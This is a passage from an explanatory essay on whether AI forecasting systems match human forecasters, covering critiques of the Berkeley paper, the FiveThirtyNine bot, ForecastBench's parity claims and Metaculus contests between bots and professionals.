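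When the researchers discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader thought instead that the model had overlooked how little time was left, and called this a failure of reasoning rather than calibration. Halawi and colleagues said this was a good point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples.

The prompts may have contributed too. The paper's general template gives the model the retrieval date as today's date, but the best scratchpad prompt, as printed, gives the date the question opened. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, at least one of the six forecasts relied on a date that could be weeks old.

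### How readers responded

In 2024, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, criticised four papers that claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting. It called the Berkeley paper by far the best of the four and said that its methodology looked serious, but objected mainly to its title and conclusions. The Berkeley researchers call a difference of more than 0.02 a "large margin" when they compare language models with the 0.25 baseline, yet they describe their system as nearing the crowd when it is 0.03 behind. FutureSearch wrote that the main finding might as well be that a large margin remains.

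FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the dispute, which it disclosed, because much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems built on language models could forecast at a superhuman level. But its objection holds up. FutureSearch cites average scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional track records, and 0.195 for the combined forecasts of all Good Judgment Open users. The Berkeley system's deficit is more than half that difference.

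The title may still be fair, since a system that falls short of the crowd could be as good as a typical member of it. The Berkeley researchers didn't compare their system with individual forecasters, so the test doesn't show whether it was. After the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract, one commenter drew a stronger conclusion than the title does: "No surprise that LLMs can match us."

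FutureSearch also complained that an example in the paper shows the system finding only YouTube links and random users' tweets. If FutureSearch meant the Starship question, it seems to have misunderstood the example. The dataset lists such links for that question, but they came from the question's background and comments, not from the system's search.

On LessWrong, the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't tried pushing the system's forecasts away from 50%. They also said they hadn't made its answers consistent, so its probabilities for a question and its negation generally didn't add up to 100%.

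Another reader noted that Metaculus and INFER weight each forecast by how long it stands, while the Berkeley test counts every retrieval date equally. Since the last date usually covers the longest stretch of time, the reader thought the test might underrate the system. The researchers agreed that giving later dates more weight should slightly narrow the gap between the system and the crowd. But their results suggest it would widen the gap. The gap was 0.024 on the first three dates and 0.030 overall, so it must have been larger on the later dates. The crowd improved faster than the system did as more news came in.

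## Claims of superhuman forecasters, and tests on questions still open

Halawi and colleagues claimed only that their system was approaching human-level forecasting. Within months, other researchers said their own systems had passed that level. Whether those systems had done so depends on how good the tests were and which humans the researchers meant.

### Which humans?

The easiest standard to meet is the average user of a forecasting site, and even a high rank among all users can be weak evidence of skill. In a contest that Metaculus held in spring 2026, one of its own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the bottom half.

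Researchers have also compared AI with harder standards: the crowd forecast, teams of professional forecasters, superforecasters and prediction market prices.

FutureSearch proposed calling an AI superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd on a large random selection of questions from a good platform, and human-level if it does as well as the crowd. A reader objected that this standard is unfairly hard because the crowd is already superhuman. FutureSearch answered that a few keen and talented people do about as well as the crowd, and that the researchers it was criticising had themselves chosen to compare AI with the crowd. Another reader added that if the crowd's advantage comes partly from more up-to-date forecasts, an AI might match it just by keeping up with the news.

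Whether an AI that ties with the crowd counts as superhuman depends on how the term is defined. FutureSearch considers such an AI human-level. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that ties with one is superhuman too.

### FiveThirtyNine

The centre used this reasoning in September 2024 to announce a "superhuman" bot called FiveThirtyNine. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, was the lead author of the 2021 safety agenda that had called for forecasting tools. He predicted that AI would soon automate most prediction markets.

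FiveThirtyNine worked much like a simpler version of the Berkeley system but used a newer model, GPT-4o. In its four-page report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (Phan and colleagues, 2024), the centre said that the bot was more accurate than the crowd in a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. FutureSearch said that the bot beat the crowd only after the researchers had adjusted its forecasts, and suggested that a fair test might adjust the crowd's forecasts in the same way.

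Halawi then ran the centre's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

He also disputed the report's assumption that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023. The model had the information that Mike Johnson replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House at the end of that month, and one of the Metaculus questions was about this. Halawi had built a rival system, and one LessWrong reader wanted someone else to check such a bad result before trusting it. Still, his questions were newer, so their answers were less likely to have been available to the model.

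One of the report's authors replied that he had screened for leaked answers more rigorously than the critics assumed, though the report gave little detail about the screening. Hendrycks also stood by the word "superhuman".

The centre had put the bot on a public website, where users could easily find its mistakes. About two weeks before the deadline, the bot gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube by October 1st, while the Metaculus forecast was 2%. It gave a 65% chance to a rise in the dollar that had a 1% chance on Metaculus. A user picked these questions because they were closing soon, so they aren't a fair sample of the bot's forecasts. But a bot that makes such mistakes on short deadlines is unlikely to match the crowd.

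*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) claimed that the median forecast of 12 language models rivals a human crowd. But it used only 31 questions and counted forecasters as equal if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. FutureSearch pointed out that by this standard, the study's human crowd, which scored 0.19, would be equal to someone who always says 50%.

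### A benchmark without known answers

Halawi, Zhang and Chen, three of the four Berkeley researchers, later helped build a benchmark made up entirely of questions about the future, so there are no answers to leak. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit. Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, is also a coauthor.

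The paper gives three reasons for abandoning backtests. The tests go out of date, as the Berkeley one did once newer models had trained on text from after January 2024. Developers' stated knowledge cut-offs are unreliable. And companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate their scores, which is easier when the questions and answers are already public.

ForecastBench adopted the Berkeley project's approach of using a language model to filter out poor questions. Its paper also cites the Berkeley system as an example of improving forecasts by giving models news articles.

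New questions come out every two weeks. Some are "market questions" from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and INFER's successor. The others are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics. An example would be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasts for dataset questions cover periods from a week to ten years.

ForecastBench scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the latest crowd forecast, which avoids a long wait for results. These scores give an early indication of performance, but they can't show that a forecaster is better than the crowd, because the crowd's forecast serves as the correct answer.

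In the first round, in July 2024, superforecasters, members of the public and language models answered the same 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast beat the best model (p < 0.001). The best models did only about as well as the median forecast of people with little or no forecasting experience, even when Karger and colleagues gave the models news articles and, on market questions, the crowd's forecast.

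### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct contest between a team of the ten best bots and ten professionals chosen for their records. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the bot team by its performance on other questions, so that a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used in the contest.

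For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event, the professionals forecast 66%, and it happens. The bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no" instead. A score of zero is a tie, and a positive score means the bots did better.

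These are the average scores per question, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Round | Bots' score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6 |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was about 82% of the professionals' probability. At −0.26, the ratio is 99.7%. Metaculus titled its spring analysis *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

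The bots' improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be luck, but the latest results don't prove that the two teams are equally good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer round. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this big 93.5% of the time, which is not the same as a 93.5% chance that they are equal.

The rough interval in the last row, calculated from the p-value, is consistent with either team being about six points better. A statistical tie can be misleading. The Q4 2024 difference wasn't significant either, yet the bots were 8.9 points behind and lost clearly in the rounds before and after.

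The summer result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, open to people and bots. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that luck plays such a large part in these contests that humans and AI were effectively tied.

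AI systems then took the top two places in the summer Cup, which ended in September. AFP reported that no AI had won before.

The Cup is weaker evidence than Metaculus's contest between teams, because whoever finishes first among so many entrants on fifty questions has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Even de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, thought in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the bots' Cup results were more like exhibition matches and didn't prove the bots equal to human forecasters. But he had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and by August he thought they were close.

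By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench.

### The dispute over parity

The ForecastBench claim comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had overall scores that the institute couldn't statistically distinguish from the superforecasters'. Its one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. As with Metaculus's bots, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one.

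Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of judgment than dataset questions, where looking up a lot of numbers quickly helps.

The institute cautioned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so comparing newer systems with them requires a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also said that its results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

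Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. It adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. It also argues that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

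Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its point about teamwork is good. A tie with superforecasters working alone doesn't show that AI can match them at their best. Its other evidence is weaker. It says Metaculus's professionals lead by "a large margin", which was no longer true in the spring and summer of 2026. It also says that in September 2025 superforecasters were 100% sure of an interest rate cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but their extra confidence improved the Brier score on that one question by less than 0.01.

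Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before the July report. In a survey the institute published in February, their median prediction was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than other experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them thought an early win would be weak evidence of forecasting skill. One reason was that, with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually come out ahead by chance.

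### Did anyone beat the market?

The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute can't compare their raw Brier scores. For market questions, it instead subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on their resolved market questions, scoring 0.0830 to the market's 0.1003. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own questions.

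Those leads differ by less than 0.005, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 questions, but those questions count for half of their overall score. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received questions on which the market was easier to beat, and found that correcting for this barely changed their lead.

Everyone in the test had seen a market price, including the superforecasters. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Good Judgment complains that AI systems may be copying these prices, and notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, but seeing the price clearly helps. Dominus found that the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering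 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

Dominus then tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market. With that many entries, a few will look good by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The comparison is harsher than it sounds because it uses the market price from the day the forecasts were due, while entrants received a price that was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077 for the newer price). The institute told Dominus that the newer price was the right comparison because entrants to its main leaderboard can use tools to find more information. Even against the older price, about three quarters of the entries on that leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

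Without the correction, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus thinks counting these results is fair, since other people had singled out both before the analysis. His argument is stronger for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before anybody knew the answers. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top of the leaderboard, so luck may still explain part of its score.

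The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment wants a different contest, in which people and AI systems keep updating their forecasts on questions that decision-makers have asked.
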